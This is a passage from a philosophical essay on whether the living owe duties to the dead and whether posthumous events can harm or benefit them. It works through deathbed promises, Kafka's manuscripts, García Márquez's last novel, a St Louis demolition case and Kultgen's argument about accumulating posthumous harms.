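These conditions can be combined, for example by using Parfit's limit to exclude the stranger and Asker's to exclude the roller coaster. The bird catalogue does well on all of them if the woman worked on it for years, never lost interest, and left notes that the agent uses. Her wish to keep her letters private passes Parfit's test and probably Asker's, but on Kauppinen's account it has little weight unless she went to some trouble to guard them. Her secret hope that someone would put up a nest box for the swifts does worst, because she did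 nothing about it and where swifts nest is hardly a fact about her life. Putting up the box would probably benefit the swifts but not her.

The needs of the living can still outweigh a wish that meets the conditions. Chan regrets that Boonin says little about how to compare the two, beyond suggesting that the strength of the desires matters. Chan's example is Paris in the late 1700s, where overflowing cemeteries encroached on the property of the living, and the city moved old bones to the Catacombs. Chan thinks the long dead would plausibly have wanted to stay where they were. But many of them may never have thought about it, and so never actually had that wish. If only actual wishes count, there may be fewer to weigh against the needs of the living than the number of dead suggests.

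## The mother's laundromat: duties to the dead without benefit to them

The conditions on a dead person's wishes matter most if fulfilling a wish can do that person some good. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now, thinks it can't, and concludes that the living owe the dead nothing. His example is Mrs White, who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat. When she dies, her son Jimmy wonders whether he may sell it. Ott asks to whom Jimmy would owe a duty to keep it going.

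His argument goes roughly like this:

1. One person owes another a duty only if the first can harm or benefit the second.
2. Jimmy can't harm or benefit Mrs White, because she no longer exists.
3. So Jimmy owes Mrs White nothing.

This leaves room for duties that concern Mrs White but that Jimmy owes to someone else, or to nobody in particular. Bowen (2022) illustrates this distinction with animals in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*. Someone who thinks animals have no rights can still think it wrong to hurt a dog, perhaps because the dog belongs to a neighbour, or because nobody should treat a living thing that way. But if Jimmy owes the duty to his mother, breaking it wrongs her, and others can fittingly resent it on her behalf.

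Pitcher would reply to Ott that the woman Jimmy harms is Mrs White as she was when alive. Ott answers with an example of twins, Mrs White and Mrs Black, who are born equally healthy in 1960. A gardening accident will paralyse Mrs White in 2015. If future frustrations harm people in advance, then Mrs White is already worse off than her sister as a child, which Ott thinks is absurd. This implication is uncomfortable, but perhaps less so than it sounds, because most of what is bad about paralysis comes after the accident, and Pitcher can say that it harms her then. Only the frustration of her wish to go on walking has to harm her before the accident.

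Ott also imagines a regular customer who knows nothing about Mrs White and switches to a laundromat closer to home. Partly as a result, White's Laundry goes out of business. It seems odd to say that the customer has harmed a dead woman, perhaps because "harmed" sounds like an accusation. But a rival who won her customers fairly while she was alive would have harmed her too, without owing her an apology.

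Even if Ott is right that nothing can harm or benefit Mrs White, his first premise is open to doubt, and a promise is the obvious test case.

### A promise at the bedside

Suppose Mrs White, dying in hospital, asks Jimmy never to sell the laundromat, and he promises. He now seems to have a new reason to keep it, even if keeping it does her no good.

Ott discusses a similar case from the philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski. Susie promises Jane that she will read a poem at Jane's funeral. If nobody owes the dead anything, Susie can sleep in that morning with a clear conscience. Wisnewski thinks this is absurd and concludes that there must be duties to the dead. Ott accepts that Susie may sleep in, though he grants that reading the poem would be nice. He compares her to someone who promises to mow the lawn at Ahmed's house while Ahmed spends the summer in Hawaii. If Ahmed sells the house in June, the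 promise lapses because he no longer has an interest in that lawn. Ott thinks Susie's promise lapses for the same reason, since Jane no longer has an interest in anything.

The comparison seems weak. Ahmed chose to give up his interest, and the promise didn't anticipate that he would. But Jane wanted Susie's promise specifically for when she died. If her death cancels it, Susie never bound herself to do anything, and Jane was wrong to think Susie had. Ott could say this about every promise that falls due after the promisee's death, but that would greatly revise what people think they are doing when they make promises to the dying, and the lawn example doesn't support it.

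He treats a promise to look after Jane's children differently. Susie can't simply hand them over to the state, but that is because she is connected to the children and knows their situation. She would have some duty to them even without the promise. Likewise, if Jimmy's sister depended on her wages from the laundromat, he might owe it to her to keep the place open. To find out whether Jimmy owes his mother anything, we have to suppose that nobody living would lose by the sale.

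It is surprisingly hard to explain why the promise would still bind him. *Directed Obligations and the Trouble with Deathbed Promises* (2015) examines theories on which breaking a promise wrongs the promisee in particular, either because the promise gives the promisee a right or because it exposes the promisee to a special kind of harm. The paper concludes that neither kind of theory, at least in its current form, can explain a duty to keep a promise once the promisee is dead. Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, argues the opposite, even for promises made at a grave. On the theories Albrecht starts from, a promise normally needs the promisee's consent, but Albrecht argues that it can bind someone directly to a promisee who can't acknowledge it. If so, Jimmy's promise should be an easier case, because his mother heard and accepted it.

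Promises between living people suggest that you can wrong someone without harming them. Bowen imagines a friend who promises to meet him at a bar. If the friend doesn't turn up, Bowen will go home before his first drink and get a lot of work done the next day. The friend's absence leaves him better off overall, but it still seems to wrong him. This doesn't quite refute Ott, who could say that Bowen is at least capable of being harmed. Still, if the friend's fault has nothing to do with making Bowen's life worse, it isn't obvious why the capacity to be harmed should matter.

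Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that every promise has a point, which is a reason to do the thing for the promisee's sake that exists before anyone promises. The promise turns that reason into a duty. They use this account to reject the idea that a wrong can consist of nothing but a broken promise. On their view, Jimmy's promise binds him to his mother only if he already had a reason, for her sake, to keep the laundromat. We would then still need to know whether anything he does now can be for her sake.

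Death also removes the person who could release him. In the National High School Ethics Bowl's *The Wishes of the Dead*, Zaina makes three promises to her dying wife Yvonne, including never to remarry. Ten years later she has kept them all, even a trivial one about coffee, and wonders whether she must go on. If Yvonne were alive, Zaina could ask to be released, and Yvonne might agree about the coffee but not about marriage. Since nobody can ask her, either Zaina's promises bind her more rigidly than any promise to a living person, or she has to judge what Yvonne would have released her from. The second seems more reasonable. If Mrs White wanted the laundromat kept because she thought it would support Jimmy, and it now loses money every month, she would probably have released him.

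### What the living gain from keeping faith with the dead

Partridge denied that the dead have interests, but still thought it wrong to break promises to them or overturn their wills. He based this on a social contract among the living. People can imagine and care about a future without them, so they make arrangements for it, but those arrangements work only if the survivors carry them out. So anyone who wants their own wishes honoured has a reason to help maintain the practice of honouring other people's.

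Partridge uses the example of Alfred Nobel. Suppose Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages. This would have changed nothing in Nobel's life. But by ignoring a dead man's will, the family would have weakened their own grounds for expecting anyone to carry out theirs. If this became common, few people would make bequests. Nobel himself might not have founded the prize in such a society.

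When a decent son keeps a promise to his mother, he usually does it because he thinks he owes it to her, not because he is thinking about his own will. Partridge accepted this, and even doubted that someone who acted only to protect his own future projects would be acting conscientiously. He answered that the contract is meant to explain why people would want to live in a society where sons feel that kind of loyalty, not to describe the son's motive.

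This argument works better for public wills than for the promise Jimmy made to his mother with nobody else in the hospital room. If he sells the laundromat and never mentions the promise, nobody loses trust in anyone. Partridge could reply that a rule permitting secret breaches would destroy trust, because every dying parent would know it applied to promises made without witnesses. That gives people a good reason to want a rule against secret breaches, but it is less clear that it gives Jimmy a reason to follow the rule when breaking it would not affect trust.

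The living may also be better off with a practice that doesn't cover the laundromat. Barry Lam, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2019), observes that founders can't leave legally binding business decisions, such as an order to keep manufacturing in their home town. Markets and fashions change, and loyalty to a dead owner's plans can quickly ruin a business. People still found businesses without that power. Lam thinks that the interests of the living fully explain what we feel we owe the dead, and that when their wishes conflict, those of the living should prevail. If Partridge's contract is a bargain among the living, it is hard to see why they would agree to give the dead much more than this. Jimmy would also owe his duty to the living, not to his mother.

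### Peace of mind

The promise gave Mrs White assurance, much as the woman with the bird catalogue felt relief when she gave her orders. But this benefit came from believing Jimmy, and nothing he does after her death can add to it.

Suppose that a last week of peace of mind adds 5, a made-up number, to the value of her life. It adds 5 whether Jimmy runs the laundromat for thirty years or starts selling it right after she dies. If she hadn't believed him, the promise would have added nothing, even if he kept it. So the promise benefits her by giving her peace of mind, and his keeping it adds nothing to that benefit.

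Jimmy's later conduct can sustain other people's trust. A neighbour who sees him keep his word may find it easier to believe her own son. Mrs White's trust presumably rested in part on what she had seen other people's children do. So the practice can benefit everyone who dies trusting in it, but each person's gain depends on what others did earlier and is complete when that person dies.

Scarre makes a similar point about reputations in *Speaking of the Dead*. If living people dread what others will say about them after they die, we can calm them by speaking carefully about the dead. Scarre accepts the force of this argument, but points out that it is about the anxieties of the living and gives no reason to care about a dead person's reputation for that person's sake.

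Assurance may also distort our reaction to broken deathbed promises. A son who never meant to keep his word deceives and wrongs his mother while she is alive. When we hear that he sold the laundromat within a week, we probably suspect that he lied to her. It is fairer to imagine that Jimmy meant his promise and changed his mind ten years later. The sale still seems to need some justification, but the case against him is much weaker.

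### Speaking for someone who can't

The argument so far would apply to any honest person who had made a promise, but Jimmy is also her son. Yotam Benziman imagines that the person dearest to him dies suddenly, and that he plays a song she despised at her funeral instead of the music she loved. Benziman denies that this wrongs her or goes against her interests, because she no longer has any. But he thinks he is right to feel that he ought to respect her taste. He was interested in her interests while she was alive, and that relationship obliges him to represent her when she can't speak for herself. Doing so makes her present again in a way, or "re-presents" her.

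This gives Jimmy a reason even if he made no promise, and explains why the customer who switched laundromats doesn't share it. It also fits the way people settling an estate ask what Mum would have said. But a representative doesn't have to get the absent person everything she asked for. Jimmy might do his job by making sure someone argues her case against selling, even if he then sells.

On Benziman's account, if a woman dies with no family or friends left, nobody's love for her could ground an obligation to respect her wishes, so a stranger who organises her funeral may apparently play whatever music he likes. That seems wrong, although the stranger could have other reasons to respect her wishes. A son who never cared for his mother raises a similar problem, since his coldness seems a poor excuse for ignoring what she wanted.

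### Whether Mrs White can have a right

If Mrs White had a right that Jimmy keep his promise, his duty to keep it wouldn't depend on how he felt about her. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a right. On the will theory, a person has a right when they have some control over someone else's duty, typically the power to demand or waive its performance. While Mrs White was alive, she could hold Jimmy to his promise or release him from it. Now she can do neither, so on this theory she has no right. The will theory also has trouble accounting for the rights of very young children and people with severe mental disabilities, which is one reason many philosophers reject it.

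The interest theory ties rights to what is good for the person who has them. Bowen distinguishes two versions:

- **Justificatory:** X has a right that Y do something only if X's interests are weighty enough to put Y under a duty to do it.
- **Nonjustificatory:** X has a right that Y do something only if Y's duty to do it serves X's interests.

The difference matters when a duty helps someone who has no claim to the help. When kidnappers force their victims to do hard labour and threaten to kill them all if anyone refuses, each victim plausibly owes it to the others to work. The work also serves the kidnappers' interests, and if that were enough to create a right, the kidnappers would have a right to the labour. Bowen therefore prefers the justificatory version for moral rights, on which Mrs White's interests would have to be part of the reason for Jimmy's duty.

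Matthew Kramer, whose work Bowen discusses, argues that the dead can have rights because they remain present in the lives of the living, through memories, possessions and influence. Bowen objects that Shakespeare would then keep his rights far longer than an obscure philosopher, and a tyrant longer than an ordinary person. Someone who died without friends or family would have none. Bowen also thinks that a right of Mrs White's should depend on something about her, and people's memories of her are facts about those people.

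Bowen argues instead that the dead have interests for much the same reason as the living. This is the familiar step from unfelt harm to posthumous harm, and if it succeeds, the dead can hold rights under the interest theory. Bowen says anyone who disagrees has to explain both why death is bad for the person who dies and how things can be bad for people who never feel them.

Cécile Fabre argues that a secret betrayal can harm the living but not the dead. When Jill secretly betrays Jack, she harms him because his experience of his life no longer matches his life as it is. If she betrays him after his death, he has no experience left to falsify. Bowen replies that this misidentifies the harm. If someone's life's work collapses without their knowledge, the main trouble is that they have accomplished nothing, and their mistaken belief about it is secondary.

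That seems right, but the existence requirement meets Bowen's challenge more easily, since it rules out posthumous harm without denying that death or secret betrayal is bad for people. The disagreement is then the same as the one over Feinberg's Cases A and B. The interest theory can't settle it, because the theory gives Mrs White a right against the sale only if she has an interest that the sale would set back.

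### Reducing an injustice after the victim's death

Stemplowska thinks that people can benefit the dead, but argues in *Duties to the Dead* that even if they can't, fulfilling a dead victim's wishes can make an injustice less bad.

On this view, justice is partly about whether people have a fair chance of getting what they care about, and some of those chances remain after they die. Suppose someone steals a novelist's manuscript from her publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, whether she is alive or dead. The wish need not concern the person's own life. Stemplowska argues that respecting people means taking account of what matters to them, and many people care as much about a cause as about themselves. So a wish that Parfit's Success Theory excludes could still count.

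The duty doesn't extend to racist projects, and perhaps not to wildly irrational ones. Sham fulfilment doesn't count either. Stemplowska imagines someone who wants to excel at judging how many people are in a seminar room, and who guesses 100 when there are 11. Bringing in another 89 people would make the guess correct without giving her what she wanted. Jimmy might be doing something similar if he kept the laundromat open with no customers, paying the bills from his own salary.

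Whether an act makes up for an injustice depends on how closely the remedy must match the loss. Suppose a murderer kills an activist who was about to give money to a forest fund. On the permissive view, fulfilling any suitable wish of hers helps reduce the injustice, so a scholarship in her name might count if she wanted people to remember her. On the narrow view, the remedy must address what the murder took from her. Nobody can restore her chance to make the donation, but if she also cared about the forest itself, someone else can still give the money.

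Stemplowska considers the objection that such remedies need the victim's consent. If vandals spoil a fence that someone is painting, a stranger shouldn't repaint it while the painter is asleep, because the painter may want to do it himself or may have changed his plans. The dead can't change their minds, so Stemplowska concludes that the goals they had remain theirs. As circumstances change, it becomes harder to know what those goals require, but some, such as many people's wish for their children to do well, are not hard to interpret.

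Suppose that Mrs White's landlord had illegally evicted her a month before she died. If Jimmy wins back the lease and reopens the laundromat, he undoes part of what the eviction did to her plans. But if she gains nothing from the reopening, one can ask what has become smaller, since both the eviction and her life are over. Stemplowska could say that how much the landlord took from her depends partly on what happens later, because he destroyed the laundromat's future only if nobody reopens it. This is close to Pitcher's claim that later events can settle how badly someone's life went. The argument avoids disputes about well-being, but probably not those about time.

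### From wrongs back to harms

Some philosophers reason in the other direction, from duties to the dead to posthumous harm. Levenbook observes that people generally resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less than the idea of posthumous harms. If such acts are wrong, the best explanation may be that they harm someone. Heathwood gives a version that needs only reasons, not duties:

1. There are possible acts that we have a reason not to do because they would harm someone who has died.
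2. If so, posthumous harm is possible.
3. So posthumous harm is possible.

The argument depends on its first premise, which needs an example where harm is the reason against the act. Heathwood thinks each example has to be examined separately. If a mortician buries Zed, who asked for cremation, he may be violating Zed's rights, breaking a promise or misusing Zed's property. It may also matter simply that Zed didn't want to be buried. Any of these could explain the reason against burying him without showing that the burial harms him. The argument can also be reversed, as in Ott's reasoning. Someone who is sure that the dead can't be harmed, and who becomes convinced that only harm could explain posthumous wrongs, may conclude that there are no such wrongs.

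We can test whether the other explanations are enough by changing Jimmy's case. In the new version, he made no promise, his mother left him the laundromat outright, nobody else depends on it, and nobody will learn what she wanted if he sells it. He knows only that she hoped it would stay open. If he still has some reason to keep it, the reason could be his love for her, the bare fact that she wanted it, or harm to her. Most people would probably say that he may sell, perhaps with some regret. So the laundromat is a poor example for the first premise, though this doesn't show that the sale is harmless to her, because people are often allowed to do things that leave someone else worse off.

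## Orders to destroy: Kafka's manuscripts and a house in St Louis

If Jimmy keeps the laundromat open, customers can keep washing their clothes there, so it is hard to tell how far he is acting for his mother and how far for them. It is easier to tell with an order to destroy something valuable, because the living usually lose when an executor burns a good manuscript or knocks down a sound house. If anyone benefits, it is probably the person who gave the order.

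Obeying an order to destroy something can sometimes benefit the living. Burning letters can spare the people mentioned in them, and if such orders are generally obeyed, living writers may feel safer keeping bad drafts. But in the cases below, most of the living people affected stood to lose if the order was obeyed. The orders were also fairly clear, and when someone had to decide whether to obey them, little had happened that the people who gave them hadn't expected.

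### What Kafka asked and what Brod did

Franz Kafka died of tuberculosis in June 1924, aged forty. He had published some stories but finished none of his novels. After the funeral his parents asked Max Brod, a writer and Kafka's closest friend, to go through his desk. Brod found two undated notes addressed to himself, which Kafka had never sent. *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod* (Cohen, 2015) gives the text of both. In one, Kafka asked Brod to burn all his diaries, manuscripts, letters and sketches "unread", and to collect and burn any of his papers that other people had. In the other, which Brod thought was earlier, Kafka named six works that could "stand", including *The Metamorphosis* and "A Hunger Artist", and begged Brod to burn everything else.

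Brod refused. He published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* between 1925 and 1927, and explained himself in a postscript to *The Trial*.

Brod's main reason for not burning the works was that he had warned Kafka. When Kafka said his will would ask Brod to burn them, Brod replied that he wouldn't. If Kafka was serious, Brod argued, he should have appointed another executor. Brod also thought Kafka had contradicted himself, since the notes disagreed about some writings and Kafka had gone on releasing new stories. He said the notes came from a time of harsh self-criticism, and that Kafka's last year had been happier. Kafka had resisted every earlier publication but had usually been fairly content with it afterward. Some of his old objections, such as that publishing might hinder his future work, no longer applied after his death.

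Brod then wrote that none of this had decided the matter. He published the papers because they contained Kafka's best work, and he said he would have done so even if he had considered Kafka's last wishes fully valid.

The warning proves less than Brod thought. Kafka knew that Brod had refused, and still left two written requests in his desk for him to find. He may have hoped that his friend would relent. Cohen prefers the explanation that Kafka knowingly chose someone who would ignore his stated wish and carry out his real one. Cohen also suggests that the order to burn everything let Kafka keep writing with a clear conscience, because none of his imperfect work would last. These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because if Kafka was sure that Brod would publish the drafts, the order can't have eased his conscience much.

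Kafka probably meant his instructions to Brod, and there is also evidence against the claim that his happier last year had changed his mind. Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal*, an extract from a book by Benjamin Balint, quotes Dora Diamant, who was with Kafka at the end. She recalled that in his last months he wanted to burn everything he had written, and that she burned some of his papers in front of him because he wished it. He was also checking the proofs of a new collection of stories as he was dying. This fits the note in which he asked Brod to keep a few finished works and burn the rest, though Brod might call it a contradiction.

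### Whether publication was good for Kafka

On ordinary versions of hedonism, Brod's choice made no difference to Kafka. On the desire-satisfaction theory, publication was bad for him in at least one respect, because it frustrated a strong wish. That wish does well on the tests of which desires count, since it was about his own work, he seems never to have abandoned it, and he acted on it by burning many papers himself.

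Kafka presumably also wanted readers. Brod remembered that Kafka took real pleasure in seeing his books in print, and Kafka was still checking proofs on his deathbed. But he could have wanted readers for his finished stories and not for his drafts.

Kafka's order may also have combined two wishes, that nobody should read the papers and that the papers should no longer exist. Diamant said Kafka wanted to free himself from "ghosts", which sounds like the second wish. An executor can fulfil the first wish without the second by locking the papers away, as Brod did with some of them. According to the London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka*, Brod published a collected edition in 1935 and then put most of what remained in suitcases.

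Some desire theorists count only what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. A defender of Brod could say that Kafka wanted the drafts burned because he thought they were failures, and would have wanted them published if he had known how good they were. But Kafka had been friends with Brod for twenty-two years and knew what an admiring reader thought of his work. He also considered the ending of *The Metamorphosis*, one of the works he allowed to stand, "imperfect almost to its very marrow". Perhaps he was misinformed about how good his writing was, or perhaps he judged it by a standard that praise would not have changed. In the second case, he might still have wanted the drafts burned even if he had been better informed.

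An objective-list theorist who counts achievement as a good has less need to ask what Kafka wanted. *The Trial* is a great novel, and if Brod had burned it, Kafka's life's work would have come to much less. This is probably the best case for saying that Brod benefited him, but Kafka had already written the manuscript, so publication could add only the part of the achievement that depends on readers. And if Kafka's aim was a finished novel that met his own standard, Brod couldn't achieve that for him. Railton's worry about objective lists also applies, since Kafka asked in writing not to receive this benefit.

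Suppose a theory counts both fulfilled desires and achievement. Say, to use made-up numbers, that burning the papers would have added 10 to the value of Kafka's life by fulfilling his wish, and that publishing them added 30 through what his work became. Publishing them then left his life 20 better than burning them would have. If the numbers were reversed, Brod harmed him by 20. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities, but it is possible that disobeying Kafka was good for him.

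Brod may still have wronged Kafka. He didn't break a promise, because unlike Jimmy he had refused to make one. But the novelist Milan Kundera, whom Cohen discusses, argued that Brod violated Kafka's moral right to control his own work and, by publishing the diaries, his privacy. Boonin's approach supports this complaint. Chan reports that Boonin includes posthumous publication among his cases and thinks we should treat cases about the dead like parallel cases about the living. Suppose Kafka had been alive in a remote sanatorium and never found out that Brod had published his diaries abroad. Most people would say that Brod had wronged him, even if the diaries made him famous. Anyone who thinks a person must exist to be wronged will reject the comparison, but it should carry some weight with everyone else.

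Kundera admitted that he would have published the unfinished novels himself. The difference, he said, is that he would have acknowledged breaking a moral law. Cohen wonders whether this is like buying an indulgence, where the sinner pays and does as he likes. But the acknowledgement could affect what someone does. A friend who thinks publishing is wrong has a reason to publish as little as possible, for example by printing the novels and burning the diaries.

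Brod seems to have felt the difficulty. In 1928 he published a novel whose narrator refuses a dead friend's request to destroy his papers, and Balint thinks Brod wrote it with a guilty conscience. The Nation quotes Brod describing what he did for Kafka as "the helping of a friend even against the wish of the friend." If that description is accurate, then by publishing the manuscripts Brod disobeyed Kafka, benefited him and perhaps wronged him.

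### García Márquez's last novel

Gabriel García Márquez spent his last years trying to finish a short novel while losing his memory to dementia. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Gabriel García Márquez's Sons Publish Novel the Author Wanted to Destroy*, he told his two sons, "This book doesn't work," and that it had to be destroyed. He died in 2014. His sons reread a version in 2022, liked it, and published it in March 2024 as *Until August*.

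García Márquez's sons argued that their father was no longer able to judge the book, not that he secretly wanted it to appear, as Brod had argued of Kafka. In Michigan Public's *Gabriel García Márquez's last novel is published against his wishes* (2024), Rodrigo García recalls that his father would read one of his own old books, fail to make sense of it, and realise that he had written it only when he saw his photograph on the back cover. Rodrigo thinks that when his father said the new novel made no sense, he didn't realise that it no longer made sense *to him*.

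This is a better reason for disobeying than any of Brod's reasons for doubting that Kafka was serious. The case resembles that of Andy, whose family should be guided by the poem he chose before his stroke. But Andy chose clearly while he was well, and it is less clear what García Márquez wanted for this book before he became ill. His editor, Cristóbal Pera, remembers him proudly reading the final scene aloud, which suggests that he once thought well of it. Rodrigo García says that both parents often told their sons to do "whatever the hell they wanted to" after they were dead. Normally a later and more specific order would cancel a general permission like that, so the sons can rely on it only if their father was too ill to withdraw it.

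Even if he was, the permission shows at most that the sons did not wrong him, not that they did him any good. To do him good, the book would have to add something to his life's work, which is less plausible than in Kafka's case. The reviews were mixed, and *Márquez's last book is an unsatisfying goodbye*, in the Oman Observer, suggests that the sons overrated the story out of admiration for their father. In their preface they write that the failing powers that kept him from finishing the book also kept him from seeing how good it was. That may be true, but failing powers can also make a book worse, and he could have been right about this one even if his judgment had become unreliable.

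Salman Rushdie, who knew García Márquez, feared that the novel would damage the dead author's reputation. Rushdie also said he did not want anyone to release his own unpublished manuscripts. Rodrigo García replied that Rushdie still has the intellectual power to decide such things and that his father had lost it. García seems to concede that an order from an author of sound mind, as Kafka apparently was, would be harder to set aside.

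The sons also give a reason unrelated to their father's good. According to Axios' *The "lost" novel of Gabriel García Márquez released* (2024), they write in the preface that they put his readers' pleasure before everything else, and call this an "act of betrayal". That is close to the admission that Kundera wanted from Brod. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they were speaking for their father, because if he could no longer give an order that counted, they had less to betray than they say.

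### The house on Kingsbury Place

Louise Woodruff Johnston died in St Louis in January 1973. In her will she ordered her executor to demolish her house at 4 Kingsbury Place, sell the land and add the money to the rest of her estate. She gave no reason. The Missouri Court of Appeals forbade the demolition by two votes to one in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co* (1975).

Neighbours and the trustees who managed Kingsbury Place, a private street of large houses, sued to stop the demolition. The heirs had not objected, and the city did not join the case. A trial judge ruled for the executor, and the neighbours appealed.

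The house and land together were worth $40,000. The empty lot would bring at most $5,000, and demolition would cost $4,350. Obeying Johnston would therefore leave her estate with at most $650, a loss of at least $39,350. By one estimate, demolition would also lower the value of the adjoining property by $10,000. Building a comparable house would have cost about $200,000.

The neighbours argued that the demolition would be a nuisance, break the rules of the street and violate public policy. The majority decided the case on public policy alone. They wrote that demolition would harm the neighbours, the community and the estate, and would be "without benefit to the dead woman". They cited earlier cases in which judges had struck down similar instructions. In one, from 1915, a Scottish woman had ordered statues of her family for a tower that the public could not enter. In an older English case,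 a woman had wanted her house sealed for twenty years.

Judge Clemens dissented. He accused the majority of assuming "psychic knowledge" of Johnston's motives, because they called her order capricious when nothing in the record explained why she gave it. He noted that Kingsbury Place already had one vacant lot, which was well kept, and that the city had made the street a landmark only after her death, at residents' request. Johnston could have demolished the house while she was alive, and he saw no legal reason she couldn't order her executor to do it afterward.

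The majority didn't defend its view that the demolition would do nothing for Johnston. A hedonist would agree with that view, but on the plain desire-satisfaction theory, the demolition would be good for her if she wanted the house gone, whether or not she explained why. Many people would struggle to say why they want cremation rather than burial, and nobody calls them capricious. Clemens was right that failing to state a motive doesn't show that there was none.

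The majority argued more convincingly that self-interest usually stops living owners from demolishing their houses, because they would have nowhere to live and nothing to sell. An owner who orders the demolition in her will doesn't suffer those losses. The judges took this as a reason for courts to supervise such orders, but it is also a reason to be cautious about how much the owner wanted the result. We know much less about how badly Johnston wanted her house gone than we would if she had knocked it down at sixty and moved into a flat.

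An order that requires no sacrifice from the person giving it can still express a strong wish. Johnston may have waited to have her house destroyed because she needed somewhere to live, and Kafka may have kept his drafts because he still hoped to finish them. Kafka also burned papers while he was alive, which is some evidence of how much he cared, but we have no similar evidence for Johnston.

If the demolition would have benefited Johnston, the majority's reasoning is incomplete, because they said there were no benefits to weigh against the injury to others. Their decision might still be right. The benefit to her would have to be fairly large to outweigh the loss of a good house and the harm to her neighbours, and nobody had shown that it was. The majority could have said so without deciding whether the dead can benefit.

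### Whom an executor serves

Lawyers describe the people who act for the dead differently than most philosophers do. Under section 3.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, an ordinary agent's authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has died. If Kafka had merely appointed Brod as his agent to burn the papers after his death, Brod would therefore have lost his authority just when he was supposed to use it.

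Executors and trustees can act after a death because their authority comes from the will or trust and from the courts that oversee it. But they owe their duties mainly to living people, the beneficiaries who receive the property and the creditors who must be paid first. The majority in *Eyerman* quoted an example from another Restatement, on trusts, in which a man leaves $1,000 to a trustee with instructions to throw it into the sea. If the trustee obeys, he is liable to the estate for the money.

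The Mercantile Trust Company, Johnston's executor, defended her order in court. If it had quietly sold the house intact instead, the beneficiaries, who would normally complain that an executor had ignored a will, would have been more than $39,000 richer. An order to destroy property is therefore especially hard to enforce, because the people with the right to complain often gain when the executor disobeys.

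Executors may serve the dead as well as the living. Johnston's beneficiaries were owed something only because she had chosen them, so an executor who looks after them is also doing much of what she wanted. But looking after the heirs doesn't fulfil a dead person's wish for something that benefits none of them.

Kafka's wishes had even less legal protection. Cohen thinks Kafka's undated, informal notes put Brod under a moral obligation but not a legal one. Kafka had given Brod some of the manuscripts, and an order to burn someone else's property has no legal force. The rest belonged to Kafka's heirs, so legally Brod needed only their permission to publish them. According to a biographer Balint cites, Kafka's father signed a contract that gave Brod that right.

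French law gives a dead artist more control. Cohen notes that artists in France who have sold a work can demand its destruction if they compensate the owner, and that after the artist's death someone else can use this right to carry out a wish in the artist's will. But someone still has to be willing to act. Kafka's order depended on Brod, who could refuse. The problem would be very different with an executor that could not disobey.

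### Whether the law gives the dead rights

Even if executors owe their duties to the living, the law may still give rights to the dead, and Smolensky argues in *Rights of the Dead* that it does. Courts usually uphold wills, burial requests and decisions about organ donation, even when living relatives would prefer something else. They sometimes uphold orders to destroy property, despite the loss to the living. Smolensky thinks these laws do more than control the behaviour of living people, because judges regularly speak of the rights of the dead and because people want to honour the dead even at some disadvantage to themselves. Smolensky relies on the interest theory of rights and holds that some interests survive death.

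Smolensky doesn't claim that these rights are as strong as those of the living. The dead can't vote or marry, and an executor can't sue someone for libelling the dead person. These rights may also lapse with time or give way to the needs of the living. Smolensky adds that the dead have less autonomy than the living, partly because they can no longer change their minds. On this view, Johnston could have had a right to have her executor carry out her will, but the neighbours' interests could have limited it.

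But a legal right doesn't guarantee that its holder has any well-being to protect. Smolensky mentions that the law treats corporations as persons for some purposes. A company can own a warehouse and sue anyone who burns it down, but nothing is good or bad for the company in the way that things are good or bad for Johnston. Lawmakers could likewise give the dead rights because doing so is useful or respectful. So even if Smolensky is right about the law, we need a further argument to show that the dead benefit when people respect their rights.

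In *Gossip and Gore*, a review of a book by Don Herzog, Williams (2018) raises a similar doubt about using the law as evidence. Herzog claims that the law rejects the view that nothing can affect us after death. Williams replies that the law is more divided. For example, one court has held that the dead have an interest in privacy, but most legal authority is against this position.

Williams does agree with Herzog that incentives for the living can't fully explain why we respect wills, and gives an example. A woman tries to leave millions to animal rights groups, but her will fails on a technicality. Her family then spends the money on a factory that processes dog meat as cruelly as the law permits. Many people will think the family has wronged her, although it has broken no law. The example is persuasive, but probably in part because of the cruelty. If the family had spent the money on a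 yacht, the wrong would seem smaller, even though this would have frustrated her wish to help animals just as much.

McBride (2020), in *Legal Obligations to the Dead*, is more sceptical than Smolensky. McBride takes it as generally accepted that the dead have no interests after death, and asks whether the interests they had while alive could justify legal obligations to their estates. Someone who agrees with Pitcher would appeal to those earlier interests. McBride contends that the most popular argument of this kind, the "Argument from Sacrifice", covers far fewer cases than people suppose once we understand what a sacrifice involves. McBride also finds no good argument for a legal obligation to the estate not to defame the dead unjustly.

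McBride's doubts do not refute Pitcher. Kafka could have had an interest, while he was alive, in what would happen to his papers, even if the law would be wrong to enforce that interest. The law also permits many things that are bad for living people, such as a friend's unkindness.

If we have obligations to the dead because of what they gave up during life, those obligations probably don't extend to carrying out orders to destroy. Johnston gave up nothing by ordering the demolition of a house she would no longer need. Kafka gave up a great deal to write, but if that gives anyone a reason to act for him, it is more plausibly a reason to keep his novels than to burn them.

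## Small harms and benefits added up over centuries

People can frustrate some wishes again and again, whereas an executor can demolish a house only once. Kultgen imagines a woman called Rosa, who lives contentedly to a hundred and finishes everything she set out to do. Her only wish about what happens after her death is a weak one, that people say only good things about her. Nearly everyone forgets her, but her neighbours think she was the Antichrist, and they start a cult whose members speak ill of her every day for thousands of years.

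If the cult harms Rosa a little each time, Kultgen argues, it will eventually have harmed her so much that her life was not worth living. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An event after a person's death can harm that person a little by frustrating a wish.
2. Later events can frustrate the same wish many times.
3. Harms add up.
4. If the harm in a life outweighs the good by enough, the life is not worth living.
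5. So enough small posthumous harms could make an excellent life not worth living.

Kultgen finds this conclusion unbelievable and gives up the first premise. The conclusion's name, "Posthumous Repugnancy", comes from Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with very good lives.

Kultgen gives no figures, but made-up ones show how the sum works. Suppose that Rosa's life is worth 1,000 units when she dies and that each day of abuse lowers that value by 0.01 units. The value falls by 3.65 units a year, so it reaches zero after about 274 years and −2,650 after 1,000 years.

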